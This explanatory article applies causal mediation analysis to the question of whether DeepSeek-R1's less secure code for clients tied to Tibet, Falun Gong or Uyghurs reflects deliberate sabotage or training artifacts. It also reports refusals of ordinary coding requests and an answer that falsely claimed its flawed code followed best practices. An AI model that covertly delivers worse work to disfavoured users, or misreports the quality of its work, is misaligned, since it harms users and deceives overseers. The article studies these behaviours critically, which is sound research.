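# Separating value-driven sabotage from data artifacts with causal mediation analysis

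## The question, and the basic ideas of mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis is a group of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study how treatments and exposures work. Researchers now also apply it to language models, where it can help explain why a model performs badly only under certain conditions.

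Suppose a model that writes code for customers usually produces a sound login page when asked for one. When the request adds that the page is for a banned religious movement, the code has security holes more often, although the programming task is the same. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, showed roughly this pattern with politically sensitive clients. This is a conditional failure, meaning a failure that becomes more frequent when the input contains some feature that doesn't change the task. That feature, here the mention of the movement, is called the trigger.

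An engineer cannot tell from the failure rate alone what to repair. Perhaps the training text contained a lot of poor code near the names of such clients and the model learned the association, in which case better examples should fix it. Perhaps the developer's reward scheme penalised any engagement with the movement, and stripped-down code was a by-product; new examples would then do little while that scheme remained in place. Or the model may represent the client as someone who ought not to get good work, and act on that. This last possibility is the alarming one, because such an aim could also affect legal advice or bookkeeping, and a model that registers the difference between what the user wanted and what it delivers might deliver good work whenever it appears to be under test.

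Value-driven sabotage here means bad work that a model produces because it represents the person or goal as one not to be served, knowing that this departs from the request. A data artifact is a failure learned from accidental patterns in the training text, with no aim behind it. Such sabotage overlaps with scheming, which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Their count includes behaviour that may only be a precursor to scheming, such as misaligned acts with no concealment. Transcripts record a model's behaviour, and the same behaviour can have quite different causes.

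### Mechanism and origin

"Cause" can refer either to the mechanism, which is what happens inside the finished model between the prompt and the bad code, or to the origin, which is whatever in training put that mechanism there. For example, a value-like representation, some internal state that marks the client as undeserving, might produce the failure. Its origin could involve a training-objective cause, which is a feature of what training rewarded or penalised that made the failure more likely, or a training-data cause, which is a feature of the examples that made the failure more likely under a fixed objective.

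Knowing the mechanism does not tell us the origin, or vice versa. The following four invented histories of the same coding model all end with it writing the same insecure login page.

| | Training-objective cause | Training-data cause |
|---|---|---|
| **A value-like representation produces the failure** | Raters rewarded replies hostile to the movement, and the model came to treat its members as people not to be served. | The training text held many stories of programmers who secretly cheat clients they despise, and the model picked up the attitude. |
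| **No such representation is involved** | A penalty on long answers taught the model to drop security checks whenever a client description took up space. | Code from the movement's own websites was old and insecure, and the model copied its style. |

The usual contrast between sabotage and artifact fits this table badly, because value-driven sabotage fills the whole upper row while a data artifact occupies only the lower right-hand cell. Tracing a failure to the training data therefore doesn't rule out sabotage. Even if sabotage is ruled out, an investigator still doesn't know whether to change the data or the reward. Real cases can also belong to both columns. The stories about cheating programmers might do no harm until a reward for taking sides reinforces the attitude. This would be an interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when two causes are both changed.

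Both questions concern links in one causal chain. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains that developers fit a generative model by running an algorithm that tries to minimise a loss function, a numerical measure of error, over a massive data set. The finished model draws each output from a probability distribution that depends on the input. The loss function and the data therefore shape the weights, the numbers with which the network computes. The weights turn the trigger and the task into internal states, which lead to the output.

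An experiment on mechanism varies the prompt or the internal states while keeping the weights fixed, whereas an experiment on origin has to change the training objective or data and train again. Prompting a single trained model, however often, can therefore give only hints about origin, because the objective and data are the same for every response we compare.

### Potential outcomes and kinds of effect

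Dividing an effect into parts requires an exact definition of an effect. The dominant framework starts from potential outcomes, the results that would follow in the same case under different conditions. Visontay, Squeglia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* that an exposure has an effect on an individual if that individual's outcome with the exposure differs from the outcome without it. The ideal test would compare two worlds that are identical except for the exposure. Nobody can do that with people, so medical researchers assign treatments at random and compare group averages.

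Language models allow something closer to the ideal, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same task twice, once with the trigger and once without. Dobriban notes that researchers can often make generation deterministic. A prompt counterfactual is a rerun that changes one feature of the prompt or environment and keeps the rest the same. Changing only one feature takes care, since replacing one client's name with another may also lengthen the prompt or shift its language.

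Let X be 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 when the code is insecure. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Here the mediator M is 1 when the model represents the client as an adversary, by whatever measure the researcher has chosen. M(x) is the value M would take with the trigger set to x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome with the trigger set to x and the mediator set to m. E[…] is an average over runs.

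The total effect is the change in the outcome when the trigger is switched on and everything after it follows:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The controlled direct effect is the change when the trigger is switched on while the experimenter holds the mediator at one chosen value m in every run:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Neither quantity gives the share of the failure that passed through the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed why that share is hard to estimate. Randomising the exposure alone does not separate direct from indirect effects. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same participants go through both conditions, cannot separate them without special assumptions. Adjusting for the mediator, then the most common method, can give biased estimates. If the exposure and mediator do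 not interact, and an intervention can block the mediator's effects, a trial that randomises both the exposure and the intervention can separate the two effects. If they do interact, that trial cannot separate them, but it can still estimate the fraction of exposure-induced disease that controlling the mediator would prevent.

Nine years later the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed definitions that make sense with or without interaction. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguished a prescriptive question, in which the experimenter dictates the mediator's value, from a descriptive one, in which the mediator keeps whatever value it would have had anyway. The descriptive question leads to the natural direct effect, the change in the outcome when the cause is switched on but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without it:

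NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because without treatment the patient would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the treatment does nothing. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero. Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring is closer to the coding model. The natural direct effect there is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's, with the men's qualifications unchanged. The coding model has the same structure, with a client's name in place of the applicant's sex and the model's representation of the client in place of the qualifications.

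For indirect effects there is no controlled version, since holding variables constant can never stop the direct path from operating. Pearl's solution was to leave the cause switched off and give the mediator the value it would have had with the cause on. This is the pure natural indirect effect:

Pure NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

One can also make the same change to the mediator with the cause switched on throughout, which gives the total natural indirect effect:

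Total NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

Published work uses "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total version. Pearl's definition is the pure version, while Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, define it with the exposure present, which is the total version. The natural direct effect and the total natural indirect effect always add up to the total effect, because the term E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels. With the pure version, the sum equals the total effect only if trigger and mediator do not interact. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of going from "off" to "on" equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the (pure) indirect effect of going from "on" to "off". The total natural indirect effect is the negative of that "on" to "off" indirect effect.

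### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the mediator is present in 10% of runs without the trigger and in 60% of runs with it, and that insecure code appears at these rates:

| | Mediator absent | Mediator present |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Trigger | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Suppose also that the rates are causal, meaning that we would get the same rates if we set the trigger and the mediator ourselves. Then we can calculate every effect from four averages.

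Without the trigger, the rate of insecure code is 0.90 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.190. With the trigger, it is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.272. The other two averages combine one trigger setting with the mediator's frequency under the other. With the trigger on but the mediator as common as it would be without it, the rate is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.212. With the trigger off but the mediator as common as the trigger would make it, the rate is 0.40 × 0.18 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.240.

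| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.272 − 0.190 | 0.082 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.212 − 0.190 | 0.022 |
| Total natural indirect effect | 0.272 − 0.212 | 0.060 |
| Pure natural indirect effect | 0.240 − 0.190 | 0.050 |
| Interaction | 0.060 − 0.050 | 0.010 |

The trigger adds 8.2 percentage points to the rate of insecure code, and 6.0 of them, or 73%, depend on the trigger bringing on the mediator. The pure indirect effect gives a share of 61%. The two shares differ because the trigger and the mediator interact. The mediator adds 10 points to the rate when the trigger is absent and 12 when it is present. The trigger brings on the mediator in an additional half of the runs, so those 2 extra points add 1 point to the indirect effect.

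The controlled direct effect is 0.02 with the mediator held absent and 0.04 with it held present. The natural direct effect is the average of these two values, weighted by how often the mediator is absent or present without the trigger: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.022. Pearl derived this weighted average as the general formula for simple cases without confounding. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives formulas for a finer split, which here divides the 0.022 into a controlled direct effect of 0.020 and a "reference interaction" of 0.002. The reference interaction comes from runs in which the mediator would be present even without the trigger, and its presence makes the trigger more harmful.

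A developer can use the different effects to estimate what different repairs would achieve. If training could stop the trigger from causing the mediator, and change nothing else, the failure rate for the affected client should fall from 27.2% to 21.2%. Suppressing the mediator altogether would lower it to 20%, and would also lower the rate for all other clients by one percentage point. Neither repair would reduce the 18% failure rate that occurs with no trigger and no mediator.

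The interaction is small in this example, but it can be large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and works with them to fight a disease. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the (pure) indirect effect is zero because the proteins do nothing without the drug. The drug still works because the two act together. A coding model could have the same structure, with bad code appearing only when the hostile representation is active and the client's name is in the prompt. An investigator who induced the representation in runs without the trigger would see no insecure code and might conclude that the representation wasn't responsible. An investigator who measured the total natural indirect effect, which keeps the trigger on, would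 attribute the whole failure to the representation.

This arithmetic doesn't establish what the mediator is. If the measure of "represents the client as an adversary" actually picks up any mention of politics, the 0.060 would be an effect through the topic and would not be evidence of a value. Showing value-driven sabotage also requires evidence that the state works like a judgement about whom to serve, and that the model has some grasp of the better code it is not delivering.

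### What the estimates assume

The example took for granted that the rates in its first table were causal. Real data earn that reading only if four kinds of confounding are absent or under control. A confounder is a variable that influences both members of a supposed cause-and-effect pair; an unmeasured confounder is one that nobody recorded. Following the list in Liu and colleagues, and applying it to the coding model, an analyst must assume that:

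1. no unmeasured variable influences both the trigger and the security of the code;
2. no unmeasured variable influences both the mediator and the security of the code;
3. no unmeasured variable influences both the trigger and the mediator;
4. no variable that influences both the mediator and the code is itself an effect of the trigger.

Controlled direct effects need only assumptions 1 and 2, while natural effects need all four. If a researcher inserts the trigger into randomly chosen prompts, assumptions 1 and 3 hold by design. This is a large advantage over logs of ordinary use, where customers with unusual names may also submit unusual tasks.

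Randomly inserting the trigger does not remove confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the tasks are hard. In triggered runs, the hostile representation appears in 80% of hard tasks and 40% of easy ones. The code is insecure in 40% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones whether or not the representation appears, so the representation has no effect on the code. Yet the code is insecure in 33% of the runs with the representation and 25% of those without it, because hard tasks make up a larger share of the runs with it. An analyst who had not recorded difficulty would report a mediated effect. Sensitivity analysis can at least quantify this risk by calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. The E-value is one such measure.

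The fourth assumption fails when the trigger has a side effect that influences both the mediator and the code. For example, mentioning the banned movement might shorten the model's reasoning, and shorter reasoning might alter both how the model represents the client and how carefully it checks its code. Measuring the length of the reasoning would not be enough to estimate the natural effects. Length is a confounder of the mediator and the code, so we need to adjust for it, but adjusting would also remove part of the trigger's effect. Liu and colleagues examined 13 epidemiological studies from 2015 and found that most gave too little detail on how far the assumptions held.

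The fourth assumption is needed because the natural effects all depend on a mixed term such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the trigger present and the mediator at the value it would have had with the trigger absent. No ordinary run shows this combination, because the trigger is either present or absent and the mediator responds accordingly. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, call it a union of two logically incompatible states, and statisticians call such quantities "cross-world". Estimating the term from separate groups of runs requires assuming that, given the measured confounders, the mediator's value in the world without the trigger is independent of the outcome in the world with it.

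A variation on the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose every rate stays the same, but the runs differ in how they respond when trigger and mediator are both on. The 10% of runs in which the mediator would appear even without the trigger then give insecure code 68% of the time, against 28% for all other runs. The average is still 32%. If those 10% are no likelier than the rest to show the mediator once the trigger is on, then every experiment that sets the trigger, or the trigger and the mediator together, gives the same figures as before. But the mixed average is now 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.248 instead of 0.212. That makes the natural direct effect 0.058 instead of 0.022, and the total natural indirect effect 0.024 instead of 0.060. No comparison of averages between groups would reveal this change.

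Statisticians still disagree about whether natural effects are worth estimating. Naimi and colleagues argued that controlled direct effects would serve public health better, since nobody can give an untreated woman the screening she would have had under treatment. Didelez (2026) lists natural effects among the cross-world concepts and points out that a framework built only on actual interventions cannot express them. Pearl defended natural effects because they answer practical questions. Suppose a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin. A company that wants to remove the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Fixing one aspirin dose for everyone would not answer this question. Pearl granted that measuring natural effects directly would require testing the same people under both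 conditions, which is rarely feasible.

With a language model, researchers can often observe the mixed outcome directly, which weakens the objection a good deal. They can run the prompt without the trigger, record the mediator's state, and then write that state into a run of the same task with the trigger. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, measuring natural effects inside GPT-2 in a study of gender bias. However, writing in the recorded state makes the network compute with a combination of states it would not have reached on its own, and its output may partly reflect the strangeness of that combination.

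## DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for politically sensitive clients

The overall failure rates in the worked example, 19% and 27.2%, are real measurements from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had released R1's weights in January 2025, so CrowdStrike could run the full 671-billion-parameter model directly and avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service.

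### The experiment

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. It kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model before any request. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and some continued with a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 wordings, which matches the published list of phrases if CrowdStrike combined 12 kinds of client with nine political endings (counting "none" as an option in both cases) and added 13 named organisations. Each model received every task under every wording five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

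Another language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. Measured against those scores, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts had no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned), but gave no other rates. In one answer, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet in invalid PHP, with secret values typed into the program, and assured the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a website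 for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page, while its site for a football fan club had milder flaws. The prompt about Uyghurs contained several triggers, so this comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

Different figures from CrowdStrike had already appeared in the *Washington Post* in September 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of R1's answers to requests for an industrial control system had flaws, and 42.1% did when Islamic State would run it. The 22.8% is more likely the rate for control systems with no group named than a general baseline, because the extract calls control systems the riskiest type of request. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* treats it as a general baseline.

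If so, the headline comparison of 19% with 27.2% overstates the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the client's business changes as well as its location. If the September and November figures come from the same experiment, specifying a control system adds 3.8 points and mentioning Tibet adds the other 4.4.

### Is there an effect to explain?

It makes sense to establish the total effect before dividing it into parts. Because CrowdStrike set the trigger and used the same tasks with every wording, the total effect is the difference between the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger. It is still uncertain whether chance could have produced that difference, which depends on the number of answers.

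Fifty tasks with five samples each give 250 answers per wording. The published rates fit this, since 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 out of 250. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates. When there is no real effect, z lies beyond ±1.96 in 5% of comparisons, so a z of 2.2 would normally count as significant (p ≈ 0.03). But CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them made a difference, about six would pass ±1.96 by chance, three of them in the harmful direction. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z to about 3.5. The Tibet result falls well short of that, and would still fall short, at 3.3, if CrowdStrike had measured the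 baseline so often that its error was negligible. Against the 22.8% baseline for control systems, z is only 1.1.

The correction would be too strict if CrowdStrike had picked the Tibetan control system in advance, but nothing in its post suggests that it did. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had singled out its most egregious results.

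It would have been better to pool the answers for each place or group. If the count of wordings above is right, each appeared with 12 kinds of client, in 3,000 answers. A rise of four points would then give a z of nearly 4, though one would also have to check that the rise did not come entirely from a few of the 50 tasks. CrowdStrike's statement about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may well rest on such pooled comparisons, but it has not published the pooled rates or the tests, which would be the best evidence for the effect.

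The judge model is another source of doubt. Its 91% accuracy is a minor worry if the errors are random, because random errors would shrink a real difference. Errors that depend on the trigger would be more serious. For example, code for a Tibetan client may mention Tibet in its comments, and the judge might grade such code more harshly. The 85 hand-scored answers cannot rule this out, because they would include, on average, fewer than one answer for each wording.

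### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control. They ran 20 tasks five times each and had a model grade the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into a database query. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set built by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses a code-scanning program instead of a judge model. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

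How much this counts against CrowdStrike's finding depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a rise from 19% to 27.2%, with n answers in each group, the standard error (SE) of the difference is √(0.352/n). The power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − 0.082/SE.

| Answers per group | Power to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
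|---|---|
| 100 (Kroiz and Singh, graded tasks) | 28% |
| 250 (one CrowdStrike wording) | 59% |
| 282 (Kroiz and Singh, CyberSecEval) | 64% |
| 410 | 80% |

At CrowdStrike's baseline, the graded test would usually have missed a real effect of 8.2 points, and the CyberSecEval test would have missed it about a third of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it about a quarter of the time. Two null results are about 3.5 times as likely if there is no effect as they are if the effect is 8.2 points, which should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't settle the matter. If the true effect of mentioning Tibet is 4.4 points, the two tests had only 11% and 23% power, so their null results are very weak evidence against it. The table also shows that CrowdStrike's own comparison was weak, since it would have needed about 1,000 answers per wording to detect the 8.2-point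 rise with 80% power after correcting for 120 comparisons.

The baseline in the graded test was very different from CrowdStrike's, with 85% of the code counted as vulnerable when no trigger was present. One reader who looked through R1's answers agreed that the code was that bad. Kroiz and Singh counted any grade of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike did not publish its cut-off, so the two studies may have been measuring different things. A baseline this high also leaves little room for an increase. If a trigger multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's Tibet comparison, the rate would rise from 85% to only 90%, and a test with 100 answers per group would detect that increase 19% of the time.

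Kroiz and Singh noted that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. They may also have used a different copy of the model than CrowdStrike did. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that R1's answers diverged from those of other models, but answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. If political training causes the insecure code, a replication could fail solely because it used a hosted copy.

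### Refusals and the code that remains

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, although its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program. It refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and, according to the Slashdot extract, did not flatly refuse requests for any other region or cause. Flat refusals therefore do not complicate the Tibet comparison as they do comparisons involving these two groups.

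A judge can grade code only if the model writes some, so any rate of insecure code for Falun Gong covers only the 55% of requests that R1 accepted, while the baseline rate covers practically all requests. Because the trigger changed which requests R1 accepted, assigning it at random no longer ensures that the two sets of graded responses come from similar tasks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks are hard and that R1 writes vulnerable code for 30% of the hard tasks and 8% of the easy ones, for a baseline of 19%. Also suppose that mentioning Falun Gong doesn't change either rate, but makes R1 refuse 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. R1 then refuses 45% of tasks overall, but hard tasks make up 73% of those it completes, so the rate of vulnerable code rises to 24%. If the two refusal rates were swapped, the rate of vulnerable code would fall to 14%, which could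 hide a real effect.

We don't know which tasks R1 refuses, so we can calculate only limits. If the trigger affects only refusal, and R1 refuses only requests that it would otherwise have answered with secure code, then all 19 vulnerable answers per 100 requests remain among the 55 that it writes, a rate of 34.5%. Any vulnerability rate for Falun Gong up to 34.5% is therefore compatible with the trigger having no effect on the code.

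The same calculation applies to the study's most dramatic number, the 42.1% rate for Islamic State. If R1 also refused 61% of the control-system requests, it wrote code for only 39%. CrowdStrike must then have left refusals out of its denominator, or the rate could not exceed 39%. Refusals alone could in principle have raised the rate from 22.8% to 58%. To reach 42.1% that way, R1 would have had to refuse 71% of the requests that it would otherwise have answered with secure code and 28% of those that it would have answered with insecure code. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but CrowdStrike has not published a list of refusals by task, which would show whether anything like it occurred.

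Researchers can account for refusals in three ways. They can compare the code task by task, which removes differences between tasks but not between runs of the same task. They can write the start of the model's reply so that it cannot refuse, then measure the trigger's effect without refusal (the controlled direct effect). Or they can count refusals as part of the outcome and measure how often the client receives sound code. For Falun Gong, that share falls from about 81% to at most 55%, a large effect that doesn't depend on the judge's finer distinctions. But the effect comes mostly from refusals, which the client can see, so it is poor evidence of sabotage.

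### Rival explanations

The September report, as quoted by Slashdot, offered three explanations. The model might be following government directives to sabotage some clients. Its training data might be uneven, with worse code from regions like Tibet than from the United States. Or the model might infer, without any instruction, that a rebellious region ought to get flawed code. In November, CrowdStrike said DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suggested instead that political training had taught R1 to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, and that these associations made it behave badly in general, an instance of emergent misalignment.

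These explanations mix claims about how the behaviour works with claims about where it came from. A directive would be an origin, and it could produce either a value-like representation or a trained reflex. The idea that R1 infers what rebels deserve describes value-driven sabotage but leaves its origin open. Negative associations could amount to a judgement about whom to serve, or they could merely pull the model towards text that usually surrounds a hated name. Still, the explanations lead to different predictions, which one can test with prompts alone.

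| | Other triggers | Other models | Ordinary coding skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate sabotage** | Worse code for any client that Beijing opposes, however good the code usually found near its name | Only models with the same directives or values | Largely intact, since hidden flaws work best in a program that runs |
| **Uneven training data** | Worse code for any place associated with poor code, whatever its politics | Any model trained on similar code, including Western ones | Worse all round, with ordinary bugs as well as security holes |
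| **Negative associations** | Worse code for anyone the training text condemns | Models with similar political training; others might react to different names | Possibly worse, along with worse help for the same client on other subjects |

No single row neatly fits all the published results on other triggers. The uneven-data account does not easily explain why R1's code was somewhat worse for Taiwan, which has a large technology industry. Insecure code rose most for Islamic State, which almost everyone condemns. This is consistent with negative associations, although Western models refuse such requests, so there is no code from them to compare. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, American clients received the most secure code. Cleaner American training code might produce that result, but a policy of harming Beijing's rivals is unlikely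 to.

CrowdStrike's list of wordings includes a sharper test, in which the client is either "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers" or the same company tracking "malicious hackers". Loyalty to Beijing should produce different rates of insecure code for the two, while poor regional code should affect both equally. CrowdStrike has not published the rates for this pair either.

CrowdStrike reported that a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, showed the same biases, often in more extreme form. If the original Llama lacks the biases, R1's answers must have been enough to pass them on. R1's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, could also be a useful comparison. *R1dacted* (2025) found that V3, which contributed to R1's training, censors political answers in similar ways but at a significantly lower rate. Part of that difference may come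 from the method, because the 10,030 test prompts were collected for their tendency to trigger censorship in R1. If political training causes the gap in code security, the gap should still be smaller in V3.

Kroiz and Singh gave R1 general programming problems and found that it solved them normally, even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 began to refuse only when they linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is only weak evidence against a general decline in quality, because Kroiz and Singh found no decline in security either. The invalid PHP in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example suggests plain incompetence, but it is a single answer that CrowdStrike selected.

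A model can write less secure code in some contexts without any hostility to the client. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks inside existing software. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when that code was secure. Insecure code with flaws that could not apply to the task made little difference, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than becoming careless. A client's name contains no code to copy, so the uneven-data account must also assume that the name leads the model to reproduce patterns from training.

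The same experiment shows why a model's ability to find a flaw in its code is weak evidence of sabotage. When the agents were asked to review their own vulnerable code, they found the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. If R1 could also find the flaw in its code for a Tibetan client, that would not mean it had left the flaw there knowingly.

### Tests of newer models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with prompts modelled on CrowdStrike's. Its main result concerned a different trigger. When the client was the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 5% and the other by 20%, while Kimi K2.5's stayed flat and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that recommends banning Chinese models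 from government work, said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional.

The selection problem is worse in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* than in CrowdStrike's study. According to the report's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs with code to score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, that would be fewer than eight runs per combination. The study did include a good prompt counterfactual for the refusals. The researchers wrote pairs of requests from American agencies that were identical except that one was directed at China and the other at Russia. They reported that the Chinese models refused the requests directed at China and complied with those directed at Russia. This ties the refusals to China in particular, but it doesn't test the security of the code.

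The most careful measurement of security comes from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open models. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) described how Hirundo had a smaller Qwen3-Coder model build the same web service 190 times for each client, then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits, without using a judge model. The attacks succeeded on 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. From these rounded figures, z is again about 2.2. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo used the task with the clearest gap among the 11 it had sampled, and that no outside group appeared to have replicated the result by 1 November 2026. The gap may therefore not be typical of other tasks. Hirundo's result also conflicts with the September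 account of R1, in which American clients received the best code.

Hirundo also intervened on the weights, using additional training to make the model forget its pro-Beijing answers. Afterwards, the gaps it had reported were no longer statistically significant. There is no obvious reason this training would remove gaps that came from poor code associated with certain clients, so the result gives some support to explanations based on political training. As Hirundo acknowledged, it cannot show whether anyone intended the gaps. One comparison, between the US contractor and a neutral client, remained significant in the modified model. A gap can also lose significance without shrinking measurably. With 190 apps per client, a gap that fell from 11 points to 6 would no longer be significant, but the 5-point drop would be smaller than its standard error of about 7.

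## DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as a mediator, and hidden confounders

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the trigger may lead to insecure code through text that anyone can read. In some of the reasoning CrowdStrike examined, R1 wrote that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and that helping it might be against policy. The mediator could therefore be whether the reasoning calls the client sensitive. A researcher could search for such remarks, grade the code that follows, and estimate how much of the trigger's effect passes through them.

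The remark alone doesn't show hostility. A conscientious programmer might call a persecuted group sensitive because its website needs better protection than most. But if the remark led to worse code, that would suggest that R1 is making some judgement about the client, not just producing poor code in response to the name.

CrowdStrike did not publish how often these remarks appeared, so we reuse the invented numbers from the worked example. Let the mediator M now be 1 when the reasoning includes a remark that the client is sensitive, and suppose this happens in 10% of runs without the trigger and 60% of runs with it.

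### Why randomising the trigger is not enough

Randomising the trigger protects the total effect of 8.2 percentage points from confounding, but it doesn't randomise whether R1 makes the remark, and whatever leads R1 to make it may also affect the code.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of this problem. A small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect on the decision. The earlier reasoning had already determined the decision, and it also produced the sentence.

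Task difficulty could do the same in the coding experiment. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of confounding, that half the tasks are hard and that difficulty doubles the chances of both the remark and insecure code, while the overall rates stay as in the worked example. The remark then appears in about 13% of hard tasks and 7% of easy ones without the trigger, and in 80% and 40% with it. Randomisation makes hard tasks equally common with and without the trigger, but this balance is lost when an analyst compares runs with the same mediator value, as separating direct from indirect effects requires. Among runs without the remark, 25% of the triggered ones involve hard tasks, compared with 48% of the untriggered ones, because a hard task with the trigger usually produces the remark. Even if the remark had no effect on the code, an analyst who ignored difficulty would report an indirect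 effect of 3.8 points, well over half of the 6.0 points in the worked example.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) condenses the assumptions behind natural effects into one condition called sequential ignorability. It requires that the treatment is as good as random, and that the mediator is as good as random among cases with the same treatment and the same variables recorded before treatment. Even data from a randomised experiment cannot show whether the second requirement holds.

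Task difficulty is the easier confounder to control for. CrowdStrike ran every task five times under each wording, so an analyst could compare runs of the same task where the remark appeared with runs where it didn't. Runs of the same prompt still differ in other ways, such as how long R1 reasons. When R1 reasons longer, it has more room to remark on the client and may also catch more mistakes in the code.

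### Recomputing the effect for each assumed correlation

To calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, Imai and colleagues use three linear equations, written here with X for the trigger and Y for insecure code:

Y = α₁ + β₁X + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂X + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃X + γM + ε₃

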